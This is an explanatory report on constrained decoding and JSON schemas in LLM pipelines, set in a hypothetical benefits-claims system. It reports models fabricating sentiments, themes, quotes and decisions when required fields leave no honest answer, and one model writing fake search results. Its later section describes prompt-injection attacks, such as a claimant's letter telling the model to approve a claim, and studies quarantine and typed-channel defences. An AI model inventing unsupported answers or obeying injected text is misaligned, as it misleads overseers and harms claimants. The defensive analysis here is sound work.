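| Model | Reasoning field in JSON | Second pass by Qwen3-32B | Switch partway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.4 | 74.8 | 75.8 |
| Llama-3 8B | 71.8 | 77.1 | 77.8 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 86.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9 | 90.1 | 91.4 |
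| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.9 | 92.6 | 93.9 |

The reasoning field did worst for the weaker models and almost as well as the alternatives for the stronger ones. On a letters task with eight names, every JSON object that Llama produced with the reasoning field under format enforcement could be parsed. But with the eight-letter rule added, only 2.4% of its answers were right, compared with 28.7% when it reasoned in free text before the switch. Qwen3-8B, however, did best with the reasoning field on the four-name version, so developers have to test the model they choose.

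Switching to the required format partway through a reply added fewer than 15 tokens per reply in these tests, far fewer than a second pass would add. But the developer needs software that can start the constraint in the middle of a reply. This is straightforward when the model runs on the agency's own computers, but a developer using a commercial interface can do it only if the interface supports it.

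Reddy and colleagues proposed having the model write an unconstrained draft first. The model is then given both the question and the draft, and the decoder enforces the schema as it writes the final answer. The draft makes the required braces and field names more probable, so the decoder has to block less. Across six models and four sets of problems, accuracy rose from 32.9% with plain enforcement to 43.5% with drafting first. On school maths, it rose from 15.2% to 39.0% for a model with 1 billion parameters and from 86.4% to 95.2% for one with 14 billion.

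The model that formats the answer can be smaller than the one that drafts it. A 7-billion-parameter model with a 1.5-billion-parameter formatter got about 91% of the school maths problems right, more than the 14-billion-parameter model did under plain enforcement. A pipeline can also generate several drafts and format only the most common answer. With 13 drafts, average accuracy on school maths rose from 78% to 83%, but most of the gain came from the first seven.

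The formatting step can add a decision that the draft did not contain, as can a second model that reads or repairs replies. The program should therefore save the draft for a caseworker to check.

### Where the studies disagree

In most of the experiments, weaker models with public weights reason better in free text than in a required format, and letting them reason first recovers much of the loss. Estimates differ on how much of the loss comes from the decoder enforcing the format. Lee and colleagues attribute an average of 1.6 points to enforcement. Reddy and colleagues found a loss of 9 to 28 points from enforcement on competition maths, and at most 5.2 points from asking for JSON.

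The answer seems to depend partly on how Reddy and colleagues marked the replies. The table combines two of their experiments on the same 500 problems. Both experiments are assumed to have used the same request for JSON, as their descriptions suggest.

| Condition | 1.5B model | 7B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 45.6 | 71.4 | 76.0 |
| JSON requested, any right answer counts | 41.4 | 71.2 | 70.8 |
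| JSON requested, only right answers in valid JSON count | 15.0 | 40.4 | 47.0 |
| JSON enforced | 15.0 | 43.6 | 47.6 |
| Draft first, then JSON enforced | 38.2 | 52.8 | 58.6 |

Enforcing JSON output lowers the 7-billion-parameter model's score by 27.6 points when correct answers count in any format, but raises it by 3.2 points when they count only in valid JSON. The proof that enforcement does no harm assumes the second scoring method.

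One explanation is that the models often ignored the request for JSON, reasoned in free text and reached the right answer in an invalid reply. Enforcement would then have prevented that reasoning. Reddy and colleagues' worked example has only an `answer` field, which would fit this explanation, while the formats in Lee and colleagues' tests left room for reasoning. But the 7-billion-parameter model got 81.6% of the school maths problems right under enforcement, which is surprisingly high for a model that couldn't write out its reasoning.

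Strict marking may also have lowered the JSON scores. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 17.4 points below free text even when it could copy the final answer from its own draft, which should be easy for a model of that size. The draft may have been worse than the free-text reply, but Lee and colleagues' experience with "10%" shows that marking can account for several points on problems of this kind.

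An agency considering enforcement should therefore compare it with the program it would otherwise run. If that program rejects every reply that isn't valid JSON, enforcement will probably produce more correct decisions. If the program already removes code-block marks, finds the JSON object after a paragraph of reasoning and retries when it can't parse a reply, enforcement will help less, and a schema without a reasoning field could make the decisions worse.

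## What does a model return when no allowed answer is true?

Nearly all the accuracy tests in the dispute over required formats used questions whose right answer fitted the format, and Nguyen and colleagues assume the same in their no-harm proof. In the benefits pipeline, suppose an upload fails and the program passes the model a claim number and a date, but not the payslip or the tenancy agreement. The `decision` field accepts only "approve" and "deny", and neither is right, because nobody has seen the evidence.

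If the decoder enforces this schema, the model has to return "approve" or "deny". It might give 98% of the probability to requests for the missing documents, 1.5% to "deny" and 0.5% to "approve" (invented figures). After rescaling, the program receives "deny" three times out of four, and this denial looks the same as one based on a payslip. If the developer has added "insufficient evidence" to the enum, the model can abstain but may still return a decision. If the schema appears only in the prompt, the model can also abstain by breaking it, for example by writing that the file is empty, which the program will treat as a parse failure.

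A developer can add a missing escape value in one line. It is harder to know whether a model will use it.

### Thirteen models and a post without replies

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested thirteen models on inputs that lacked the evidence for an answer. The main test used 40 social-media posts. The models received each post's like and reply counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not the text of any reply, and had to describe how people had reacted.

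The post and the question stayed the same across three answer formats. The first was two to four sentences of prose. The second was a JSON object whose fields all had an escape value, either `insufficient_evidence` or `null`. The third was a JSON object with no escape values and required fields for the overall sentiment from a fixed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative reaction. The prompt requested these formats, but the decoder did not enforce them.

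Any specific claim about the replies had to be invented, so ordinary code could score the JSON. A language model scored the prose, and its scores matched those of a second model from another family 93% of the time. The table shows the percentage of trials in which each model invented an answer.

| Model | Prose | JSON with escape values | JSON with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
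| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 (refused 39 of 53 times) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 (refused every time) |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65 | 92 | 100 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92 | 98 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
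| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98 | 100 | 100 |

GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 1 of 40 trials when it answered in prose, and in all 40 when it had to fill in required fields. For instance, it reported that opinion was "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had never seen. It abstained every time the schema had an escape value, so the failure cannot come from overlooking the missing replies.

Usman concludes that the form causes hallucination. That fits the GPT-5.5 results well, but the nine open-weight models already invented a reaction in 91% of prose trials on average, so required fields could not raise their rate much. Only GPT-5.5 and the smaller Gemma model did more than 20 percentage points worse with required fields than with prose.

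Adding escape values did not help most of the models. GPT-5.5 and Opus already abstained in prose. Among the others, only Gemma 4 26B did much better with escape values than in prose, and it still invented an answer in 60% of trials. The smaller Gemma model did worse. An agency that adds "insufficient evidence" to its enum and runs a small open-weight model could therefore still get a decision on nearly every empty file.

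Haiku and Opus mostly avoided inventing answers by breaking the required format and explaining in prose why they could not fill in the fields. A strict parser would count these replies as failures, and a program that retries them may eventually get an invented decision. Usman infers from the differences between the three Claude models that resistance to schemas with no true answer comes from training, not size. But the models also belong to different generations (4.5, 4.6 and 4.8), so the comparison does not isolate either factor.

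### What happened under enforcement

Usman repeated the test on five of the open-weight models with constrained decoding, which prevents models from refusing in prose. The models invented answers in 98–100% of trials without escape values and in every trial with them.

In the 200 trials with escape values, no model used one for the sentiment, the themes or the representative reaction. Two models used escape values a total of 12 times, always for a fourth field, the level of controversy. In a typical case, the model called the sentiment positive, listed three themes, quoted a reaction that nobody had written and then gave the level of controversy as `insufficient_evidence`.

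A simple explanation for this is that `insufficient_evidence` was less probable than "positive" in one field and sometimes more probable than the alternatives in another. Usman instead thinks the models recognize the option but avoid it where using it would mean not giving an answer. Logging the probability of the escape value in each field would show whether it was nearly chosen or was never likely. If it was nearly chosen, a better prompt might be enough.

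The enforcement test included no commercial models. This matters most for Haiku and Opus, because enforcement would block the prose refusals that kept their rates low. Their results with required fields therefore do not show how they would behave under an enforced schema.

### Fields that cannot hold a warning

Usman's other test used 20 customer-support tickets. Each ticket had details such as call length and priority, but instead of the conversation it had a note that nobody had transcribed the audio. The schema required the customer's sentiment, the main complaints and a representative quote.

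GPT-5.5 again invented nothing when it answered in prose or could use escape values. With required fields, it made up a sentiment in all 20 trials, usually inferring from a high priority and several earlier contacts that the customer was "frustrated". It made up complaints in 3 of the 20 and never made up a quote, because it could write "no quote available" in a text field. Usman nevertheless writes in the abstract that the model quotes customers it never heard.

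In the benefits pipeline, a model that behaved like this might return the following for the claim with the missing file:

```json
{"monthly_income": 0,
 "reason": "No documents were available to assess.",
 "decision": "deny"}
```

The reason is true, and a caseworker who read it would look for the documents. But the program branches on `decision` and sends a refusal. The income field is just as misleading, because the model had to enter a number and 0 looks like the income of someone who earns nothing.

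The three Claude models invented nothing about the tickets. With required fields, Haiku and Sonnet refused in prose every time. Opus returned valid JSON of its own design, with a status of `insufficient_data` and a field giving the reason. Sonnet's invention rate was 90% for crowds and 0% for customers. Usman suggests that safety training may discourage inventing an individual's words more than summarising a crowd. Asking for a verbatim quote may also have made the missing evidence more obvious.

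When the tickets included a transcript, all four commercial models filled in every required field correctly in 20 of 20 trials. They therefore refused because evidence was missing, not because of the schema.

*PhantomFill* has one author and covers two kinds of synthetic input, all in English. A model that invented nothing in 20 trials could still have a true invention rate of up to about 14%. Usman ran the commercial models through their makers' command-line tools, which may add their own instructions. The jump from 2% to 100% is far too large to be chance, but it comes from one model on templated posts, and GPT-5.5's rate on real benefit claims could be quite different.

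### Newer models and missing options

Multiple-choice tests offer related evidence, since a tester can remove the right option and see what the model does. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) reports such a test on questions that GPT-4o had answered consistently, with instructions that allowed the reply "no answer". GPT-4o gave that reply for about 60% of the questions and picked a wrong option for the rest.

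Kim and Jung (2026) ran a similar test on more recent models in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*. They took 1,118 maths problems from MMLU-Pro, removed the correct option and told the models to answer ABSTAIN if no listed option was valid. The models could reason before answering. The last column of the table covers only the problems that a model had solved in every run with the correct option present. All figures are percentages.

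| Model | Right when the answer was listed | Wrong option chosen after its removal | The same, for problems it always solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.3 | 11.6 | 10.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 97.5 | 14.4 | 12.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7 | 20.7 | 19.4 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2 | 9.9 | 9.1 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 78.1 | 52.2 | 45.5 |

All the models in the table except GPT-4.1 nano chose a wrong option less often than GPT-4o had, though on different questions. But even a model that reliably solves a problem will sometimes choose a wrong option after its own answer is removed from the list. Some of these choices may be legitimate, because the filtering could have missed an equivalent form of the answer. If several models chose the same remaining option, that would suggest the filtering had missed one.

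GPT-5 mini did much worse on 340 questions from a range of subjects, picking a wrong option 46.5% of the time. In maths, a model can calculate the answer and find that it isn't listed. In most other subjects, it has to judge how well each option fits, and one always fits best. A benefits decision is more like those subjects.

The prompt also stated a score of 4 points for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A model with a probability p of being right gains 4p − (1 − p) = 5p − 1 points on average by answering, so it should answer whenever p is above 20%. The threshold rises to 33% with a penalty of −2 and falls to 11% with −0.5. Changing the penalty between these values moved the error rate in the last column by at most 1.5 percentage points in the six models tested, so the stated penalty apparently had little effect on their answers. The wording had a larger effect. When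 the prompt gave the scores but did not mention that all the options might be wrong, Gemini 3.0 Flash's error rate rose from 9.1% to 31.2%, and GPT-5 mini's from 12.8% to 23.5%.

Some newer systems, called decision models, take a case and a list of choices and return a probability for each choice instead of writing text. The probabilities add up to 1, so if the only choices are "approve" and "deny", one of them must get at least 0.5 even when the file is empty. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) tested three such models (TypeSafe AI's Jev, Liquid AI's d1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions). When no choice was correct, the average probability of the top choice ranged from 0.49 to 0.87, depending on the model and the task. A program that acts on anything above 0.5 would have accepted many of these answers.

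Munot then added "none of the above" to the lists. The table shows how often each model chose that option when it was the only correct one.

| Other choices in the list | Jev | Liquid d1 | GPT-6 Luna Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated tools | 95% | 98% | 93% |
| Unrelated passages | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Passages on a similar subject | 84% | 88% | 79% |
| Articles of human rights law | 37% | 7% | 17% |

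The models almost always used the escape value when the other choices were unrelated to the question, but they seldom used it in the legal cases. Those cases asked which of ten articles of the European Convention on Human Rights a state had violated, and the right answer was none of them. Part of this gap may arise because the law is difficult, since a model that misjudges a case will name an article for reasons unrelated to the escape value. The result is still discouraging for a benefits agency, because "approve" and "deny" are plausible answers to every claim.

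### Choosing no tool

Many pipelines let a model call tools, which are functions that the program runs for it, such as a search of the tenancy register. Developers often restrict the choice to an enum of tool names. The enum needs a "no tool" entry, which the model should choose when no tool suits the request.

*The Format Tax* found that enforcement reduces accuracy only slightly, but it excluded tool calls from its conclusions. Janghoon Lee's *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) tested tool calls with three small Qwen3 models in English and Korean. Each of 200 requests appeared once with a suitable tool among ten candidates and once with ten unsuitable ones. The prompt always told the model to answer "None" if no tool applied, and the enum always included "None".

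Lee compared three ways of generating the answer from the same prompt. In the first, the model wrote freely for up to 256 tokens. In the second, the software stopped it at the end of the first line. In the third, the model again had one line, and the decoder allowed only the ten tool names and "None". For requests without a suitable tool, the table gives the percentage on which the model correctly abstained.

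| Model and language | Free | One line | One line with enum | Change from free to enum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, English | 65.0 | 59.0 | 35.5 | −29.5 |
| 0.6B, Korean | 64.0 | 44.0 | 63.5 | −0.5 |
| 1.7B, English | 77.0 | 74.5 | 50.5 | −26.5 |
| 1.7B, Korean | 73.0 | 61.5 | 48.5 | −24.5 |
| 4B, English | 57.0 | 57.0 | 48.2 | −8.8 |
| 4B, Korean | 58.2 | 57.7 | 59.7 | +1.5 |

Abstention became clearly less accurate in four of the six rows, although the model could have answered "None" every time. One likely reason is that the enum forces the model to start with a tool name or "None", while a free reply can begin with other words and reach "None" later. In an exploratory analysis, Lee found that the loss grew steeply once the decoder blocked more than about 48% of the probability at the first token. The no-harm proof does not rule out such losses, because it counts only answers in the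 exact required form.

In Korean, the smallest model's abstention score fell by 20.0 points when it was stopped after one line, and enforcing the enum recovered 19.5 of them. Comparing only two of the three conditions would therefore mislead a developer. Free replies and the enum differ by only −0.5 points, which would suggest that enforcement had no effect. A developer who compared only one-line replies with the enum would conclude that enforcement made the model better at abstaining.

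The enum helped mostly by making answers readable. Across all the rows, it turned 698 failed abstentions from the one-line condition into correct ones, and in 545 of these the earlier reply had contained no readable answer. In none of the 698 had the model already made the right decision and been marked wrong because of the scoring rule. The enum also made the two smaller models 17 to 24 points more likely than with free replies to name a tool when none fitted.

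On requests that needed a tool, the enum improved accuracy by 10 to 63 points for every model in both languages. Average accuracy across both kinds of request rose by 7.7 points, so an overall score alone would not show the loss in abstention. For the benefits pipeline, this means testing claims with missing evidence separately.

The repairs may matter less in practice than in Lee's tests. Lee sent the prompts as plain text for the model to continue, and between 9% and 65% of the unconstrained replies were unreadable. With the chat format that most deployed systems use, fewer than 2% were unreadable, so an enum would have few replies to repair. The three models also come from one family, and the largest has only 4 billion parameters, so the losses may differ in size for larger models.

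### When the schema blocks the search

When a claim is missing a file, the best response may be to fetch the file. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, found that a schema can prevent a model from doing this. They gave seven models business tasks that required a web search or another look-up. With tools available and no schema, every model called a tool in every run. When they also turned on a JSON schema for the final answer, the six open-weight models stopped calling tools entirely, while GPT-5.4-mini still called a tool in every run.

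The cause, at least for the Qwen models, is that the decoder prevents tool calls. These models call a tool by writing a tag that starts with an angle bracket, but a JSON object has to start with a brace, so the decoder blocks the tag at the first token. Ordinary JSON allows an angle bracket inside a text field, but there it would only be text. Li and colleagues traced this through the code of SGLang, a program for running models, and saw the same behaviour in another program, vLLM.

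This kind of mask overrides the model's training and instructions, so tool calls stayed at zero even when the prompt demanded a search, when the software was set to require a tool call, and when the schema had only one to three fields. They also stayed at zero after further training on up to 6,000 examples. Li and colleagues also propose that the models prioritize the schema over calling a tool, but the mask alone can explain the missing calls.

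The models still filled in the object, some with empty lists. Qwen3.5-122B entered "Simulated Web Search Results" as a buyer's background. In other outputs, the model wrote in a field that a search was needed, although it had made none. A benefits program that checked only the schema would accept all of these outputs.

Separating tool use from JSON formatting solved the problem. The model first calls tools without a schema, and a second call then turns the results into JSON with the schema enforced and the tools switched off. In the production system where Li and colleagues had first noticed the failure, this required an extra call but raised the share of runs that both used tools and returned valid JSON from 0% to 100%. Each condition had only five runs per model, too few to estimate a small effect, but chance does not explain a change from every run to none in six models. GPT-5.4-mini's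 result suggests that serving software can also avoid the conflict by letting the model call tools before the schema takes effect.

### When several answers are defensible

An enum can also fail when more than one of its values is true. Suppose a household earns £2,160 a month and its tenancy has ended. Both facts justify a denial, but a single-value `denial_reason` field can record only one. If the letter mentions only the income, the claimant may resolve that problem, apply again and receive a second refusal over the tenancy.

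Forced choices cause a subtler problem when an agency uses a model as a grader, for instance to judge the clarity of refusal letters, and checks it against human ratings. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) compares two ways of collecting these ratings. Raters either pick one option (forced choice) or select every option they find reasonable, which the paper calls response set elicitation. With the second method, a rater who finds both "yes" and "no" defensible can select both.

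If 60% of raters answer "yes" to whether a letter is clear and 40% answer "no", the raters may disagree, or they may all find both answers reasonable, with 60% happening to prefer "yes". Forced-choice ratings look the same in both cases. In the second case, a model that answered "no" would disagree with most of the raters, although none of them would call its answer unreasonable. The agency might then replace a good grader or retrain it to copy an arbitrary preference.

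Probabilities from a decision model don't solve this either. One of Munot's examples asked which of two tennis players is older, and the models had to choose every passage that supported the answer. Two passages each gave one player's date of birth, so both were needed, but all three models gave one passage a probability above 0.90 and the other below 0.10. When a list contained five identical copies of a correct choice, Liquid d1 and GPT-6 Luna Decisions usually gave most of the probability to a single copy. They picked the first copy in 76–98% of their answers.

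When a list has several correct choices, accepting every choice above a certain probability often fails to select exactly those choices. Munot tried all thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Even the best threshold for each model and dataset, chosen with the answers known, selected exactly the right set in only 34–64% of cases. For lists of ten choices, these best thresholds were between 0.02 and 0.08, far below the 0.25 in an example from TypeSafe's documentation. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each choice did worse in eight of nine comparisons.

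### Choosing and testing a remedy

The easiest way to guard against a missing file is to add a line of code that checks for the documents before the program calls the model. This check cannot detect a payslip that is illegible or belongs to someone else, so the schema still needs an escape value.

Every required enum should have an escape value, as should fields for numbers and dates, where the model has no room for a warning. The prompt should say plainly that possibly none of the other values applies. In Kim and Jung's tests, saying this cut the number of wrong choices by between a third and 70% compared with stating only the scores. But an instruction cannot replace the escape value. Usman told six models not to infer any sentiment, and with required fields this made no difference to four of them, including GPT-5.5, although each model had only ten trials.

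A single value such as "insufficient evidence" does not tell the program what to do next. Opus's self-made refusals suggest a better form, which a developer could offer as an alternative to the normal object:

```json
{"status": "insufficient_data",
 "missing": ["payslip", "tenancy_agreement"]}
```

The program can read this object without guessing, request the two documents and hold the claim. A decoder that enforces the schema will block this object unless the schema explicitly permits it. Usman recommends training models to produce such refusals but did not test them as a schema option. A model that fails to return `insufficient_evidence` when it should may well fail to return this object too.

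For fields where several values can be true, such as the reasons for a denial, the schema can accept a list. The list should have no minimum length, and the schema needs a separate value for missing evidence so that an empty list is not ambiguous. "Select all that apply" could also be useful for the decision itself. If the model selects both "approve" and "deny", the program can treat the claim as uncertain and send it to a caseworker. Munot's study tested only decision models, so its results do not show whether language models that write out such a list do better.

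The agency has to test whether a given model uses its escape value on the kind of case the agency handles. It could take claims with known outcomes, remove the payslip or the tenancy agreement from a copy of each, and run both versions through the finished pipeline with enforcement on. It would then count how often the model decides when the evidence is missing and how often it abstains when the evidence is present. The agency needs both counts because a model that always abstains would score perfectly on the incomplete claims while sending every claim to a caseworker.

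The incomplete claims should include near misses, such as an expired tenancy agreement or a payslip for the wrong month, because the models in Munot's study did well with unrelated choices and badly with plausible ones. If the model makes no unsupported decisions on 40 such claims, the true rate could still be as high as about 7%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 300 claims without an error. A new version of the model or the schema needs a new test, because the rate at which Sonnet invented answers fell from 90% to zero when only the subject and the fields changed.

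## Does restricting the answers protect a pipeline against hostile input?

None of the test claims with missing documents contained anything meant to mislead the model. In practice, a person who stands to gain from a decision may add text to a document to get the answer they want. Restricting the model's answers prevents most of the harm such text could do, but the text could still change the answer from "deny" to "approve".

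### Text that the model takes as an instruction

A prompt injection is an instruction that someone puts in outside content, such as an email or an uploaded letter, to make a model do something its user did not ask for. In the benefits pipeline, a letter might contain a sentence telling the model to approve the claim. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people.

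This can work because the agency's prompt and the claimant's letter reach the model as a single text. A developer can mark the letter as untrusted and warn the model about it, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that these measures do not create a hard security boundary. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) tested a prompt that listed the permitted web addresses and told the model to refuse all others. Every model withstood the direct attacks, but results were inconsistent against indirect ones.

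*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) found prompt injections in real job applicants' résumés from one platform's databases, but it did not measure whether the injections changed any decisions.

Dongol (2026) points out in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* that testing a pipeline against known attacks can't show that it is safe. Dongol cites research in which attackers got past twelve recent defences by adapting to each one. Some developers therefore assume that the model will obey injected text, and limit what can happen when it does.

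### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the work between two models. The privileged model can use tools but never receives untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model without tools. An ordinary software controller passes values between them. It usually gives the privileged model only a name such as `$VAR1` in place of the quarantined model's output, and fills in the text later. Willison allowed an exception when the quarantined model sorts text into fixed categories, in which case the controller can check that the answer is one of them and pass it to the privileged model.

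*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) bases its method on this exception. The quarantined model may send the privileged model numbers, true/false values and enum values that the designer has vetted, but no free text. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* likewise recommends enums and fixed schemas between the steps of a pipeline.

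In the benefits pipeline, the arrangement could work like this:

1. The developer fixes the questions and the form of each answer in advance. `monthly_income` is a whole number from 0 to 9,999 or `null`, and `tenancy` is "current", "expired", "missing" or "unclear".
2. The controller gives the documents from one claim to the quarantined model, which cannot make payments, send letters or open other claims.
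3. The quarantined model returns `{"monthly_income": 1260, "tenancy": "current"}`. Constrained decoding enforces the schema, and the controller checks both values against it again.
4. The deciding component receives the two values and none of the text. Here it can be ordinary code that compares £1,260 with the limit of £1,800. If the rules call for judgement, it can be a privileged model.
5. The controller pays the claim and sends a letter. If the letter has to name the landlord, the privileged model writes `$LANDLORD`, and the controller inserts the name just before sending.

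The earlier schema also had a `reason` field. The controller can store the field's text for a caseworker, but must not pass it to a privileged model, because it could contain an instruction.

Giving the quarantined model one claim at a time also protects other claimants. If the prompt contained 20 claims, text in one claim could change the decisions on the other 19. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) recommend making a separate model call for each document, then combining the restricted results.

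Whoever writes a schema can influence the model's behaviour, so schemas must come from a trusted party. *OI-Bench* (2026) found that the wording of answer options can have this effect.

### How much a restricted answer can carry

A field with k allowed values carries at most log₂ k bits of information. The `tenancy` field has four values, so it carries at most 2 bits per call, or 2,000 bits (250 bytes) over 1,000 calls. The limit holds even if each question depends on the earlier answers, because 1,000 answers can form at most 4¹⁰⁰⁰ different sequences.

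| Field | Most it can carry in one call | Most it can carry in 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|
| True or false | 1 bit | 125 bytes |
| Enum with four values | 2 bits | 250 bytes |
| Enum with ten values | 3.3 bits | 415 bytes |
| Whole number from 0 to 9,999 | 13.3 bits | 1,661 bytes |
| Text of 500 plain characters | 3,285 bits | about 411,000 bytes |

One 500-character `reason` can carry more than 1,000 answers from the `tenancy` field.

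*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) uses this measure to decide what an agent (a model that can take actions through tools) may do after reading untrusted text. It ranks output types by capacity. A policy might allow an important action based on a true/false answer but not one based on free text, because the untrusted text can influence a true/false answer by only 1 bit.

In the benefits pipeline, the `tenancy` field can't pass on an instruction to email a file to someone, because the deciding component only receives one of four words that the developer chose. In theory, 1,000 answers could together encode 250 bytes, enough for a short paragraph, but code that only compares values wouldn't turn the answers back into text or follow any instructions in it.

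The restriction also makes it hard to leak long secrets. A British National Insurance number consists of two letters, six digits and a final letter from A to D. That allows up to 2.7 billion combinations, or 31.3 bits, so leaking a number would take at least 16 answers from the `tenancy` field. An outsider would also have to see those answers, and a claimant normally sees only the decision. It is still safest to give the quarantined model no secrets beyond the claim itself.

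Numbers need limits too, because a number of unlimited length can carry any amount of information. Jacob and colleagues argue that a number cannot contain a command, which is true of an income in pounds but not of a number of any length. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) require a minimum and a maximum for every number, and allow at most ten options per enum and five questions about each piece of untrusted content. With these limits, five enum answers can carry about 17 bits.

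These figures cover only the answers. An outsider may also learn something from error messages or response times. Dongol analysed an agent that could send only replies whose exact text the user had approved. An attacker who saw only the messages learned nothing extra, but one who also saw when each was sent could learn whether a private value matched the approved reply.

### Measured protection and lost usefulness

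Jacob and colleagues built three agents, each with and without the restriction. The first shopped online, and its quarantined model turned every product review into two scores from 0 to 10. The second arranged meetings by email and received the other person's suggestions as a list of fixed time slots. The third repaired software and received a bug's category and location in the code, but not the written bug report. The first two agents used GPT-4o, and the third GPT-5.2.

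| Agent | Tasks completed, unrestricted | Tasks completed, restricted | Attack success, unrestricted | Attack success, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Meetings | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Software repair | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The restriction did not measurably reduce performance in shopping or scheduling, but the repair agent fixed about a third fewer bugs. Jacob and colleagues attribute this drop to losing the written explanation in a bug report, which often matters for the repair. A benefits agency could have the same problem, since typed fields can hold an income or a tenancy date but not a letter explaining why someone's wages stopped for two months.

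Nikolić and colleagues tested a similar design on agents that use websites. Their software hides reviews, comments and other untrusted parts of a page from the agent. The agent can query a quarantined model about a hidden part and receives a number, a date, a true/false value or an enum value. The original attacks in the benchmark no longer worked on recent models, so the researchers strengthened them. The stronger attacks succeeded 17% of the time against an undefended Claude Sonnet 4, 8% with a defensive prompt and 0% with the restriction. With only twelve attack goals, the first two rates are uncertain. The 0% doesn't depend on the sample in the same way, because the design leaves no route for an injected instruction.

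That guarantee holds only if the developer correctly labels every untrusted part of the page. When the researchers wrongly labelled one element as trusted, 6% of the attacks succeeded. In a benefits pipeline, the equivalent mistake would be to pass on an uploaded file's name because it seems harmless, even though the claimant chose it.

On ten purpose-built websites, the restricted agents completed about as many tasks as the unrestricted ones, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. On GitLab, a real platform for software projects, the agents gave up on four of 41 task types because these required free text, such as a contributor's name. They could complete these tasks if a user approved the text before the agent saw it.

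### Wrong answers that fit the schema

Most of the attacks in these tests tried to make an agent do something extra, such as reveal a calendar or delete a project. A dishonest claimant only wants the pipeline to return "approve" instead of "deny", and even an enum limited to those two values allows that. Dongol treats this as the remaining risk of the two-model design, in which an injection can no longer issue commands but can still corrupt an answer.

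*Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026) measured how far injected text can shift such a judgement. Among candidates of equal quality, the attack succeeded about 86% of the time with DeepSeek-V3.2 and moved the résumé up by about four places on average. With GPT-4o-mini, it succeeded 7.4% or 59.7% of the time, depending on the type of wording. These models ranked pools of candidates, and newer ones may resist better, so the rates do not apply to benefit claims. But they show that restricting the output to a rank does not prevent injected text from biasing the judgement.

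The shopping agent avoided this problem partly by using the median score of all a product's reviews, which a single hostile review can barely change. But a claim usually has only one tenancy agreement and one or two payslips, so one altered answer can decide the outcome.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this risk in their résumé-screening example. A malicious résumé can raise its own ranking but cannot lower anyone else's, and they note that its author could achieve the same by submitting a particularly good-looking résumé. In the benefits pipeline, the equivalent would be a forged payslip. Both frauds can lead to the same payment, but the injection is easier to catch. A forged payslip shows £1,260 to everyone who opens it. If injected text makes the model return 1260 for a genuine payslip that shows £2,160, a caseworker who opens the file will see the difference immediately.

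Asking for facts instead of a decision also helps, because a program can compare an income with the employer's data and a tenancy with a register, but has nothing to compare "approve" with. When an agent is looking for one particular item in a list, Nikolić and colleagues suggest asking about every candidate and treating more than one "true" as a sign of tampering. The benefits program could similarly hold a claim if two payslips for the same month gave different incomes.

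The agency can measure the remaining risk by running the same claim with and without injected text. Without the clean copy, a tester might attribute an approval to the attack when the claim would have been approved anyway. *ResumeShield* (2026) makes this comparison for résumés and counts an attack as successful if the model obeyed the injected instruction, the score rose by more than 10 points out of 100, or the verdict improved to the best category. A low success rate would apply only to the attacks tested.

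### Which outputs still need a person

A person needs to check an approval if it depends on a value that the model took from the claimant's own documents and that no trusted source confirms. The caseworker has to open those documents, because a manipulated 1260 looks the same as a correct one. If the employer's data confirms the income and the register confirms the tenancy, injected text in the file can't change the result, and the claim doesn't need this check.

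Denials need the same check if they depend on a document from someone with an interest in the outcome, such as a landlord who wants the tenant to leave.

A person also has to approve any free text before it reaches a privileged model. This works only if approval requests are rare. Willison expects users who must approve every action to click "OK" as fast as possible, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. An agency can reduce the number of requests by adding a typed field for any fact that caseworkers often have to approve as text, such as the date a job ended.

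## How many decisions must people review once every output parses?

Some claims need a caseworker's review however confident the model is, such as a claim approved on the basis of an unconfirmed payslip. Other claims reach a caseworker only because the program could not read the model's reply. Schema enforcement ends this second kind of review, often without anyone having decided that those claims no longer need a person to check them.

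### The reviews that enforcement removes

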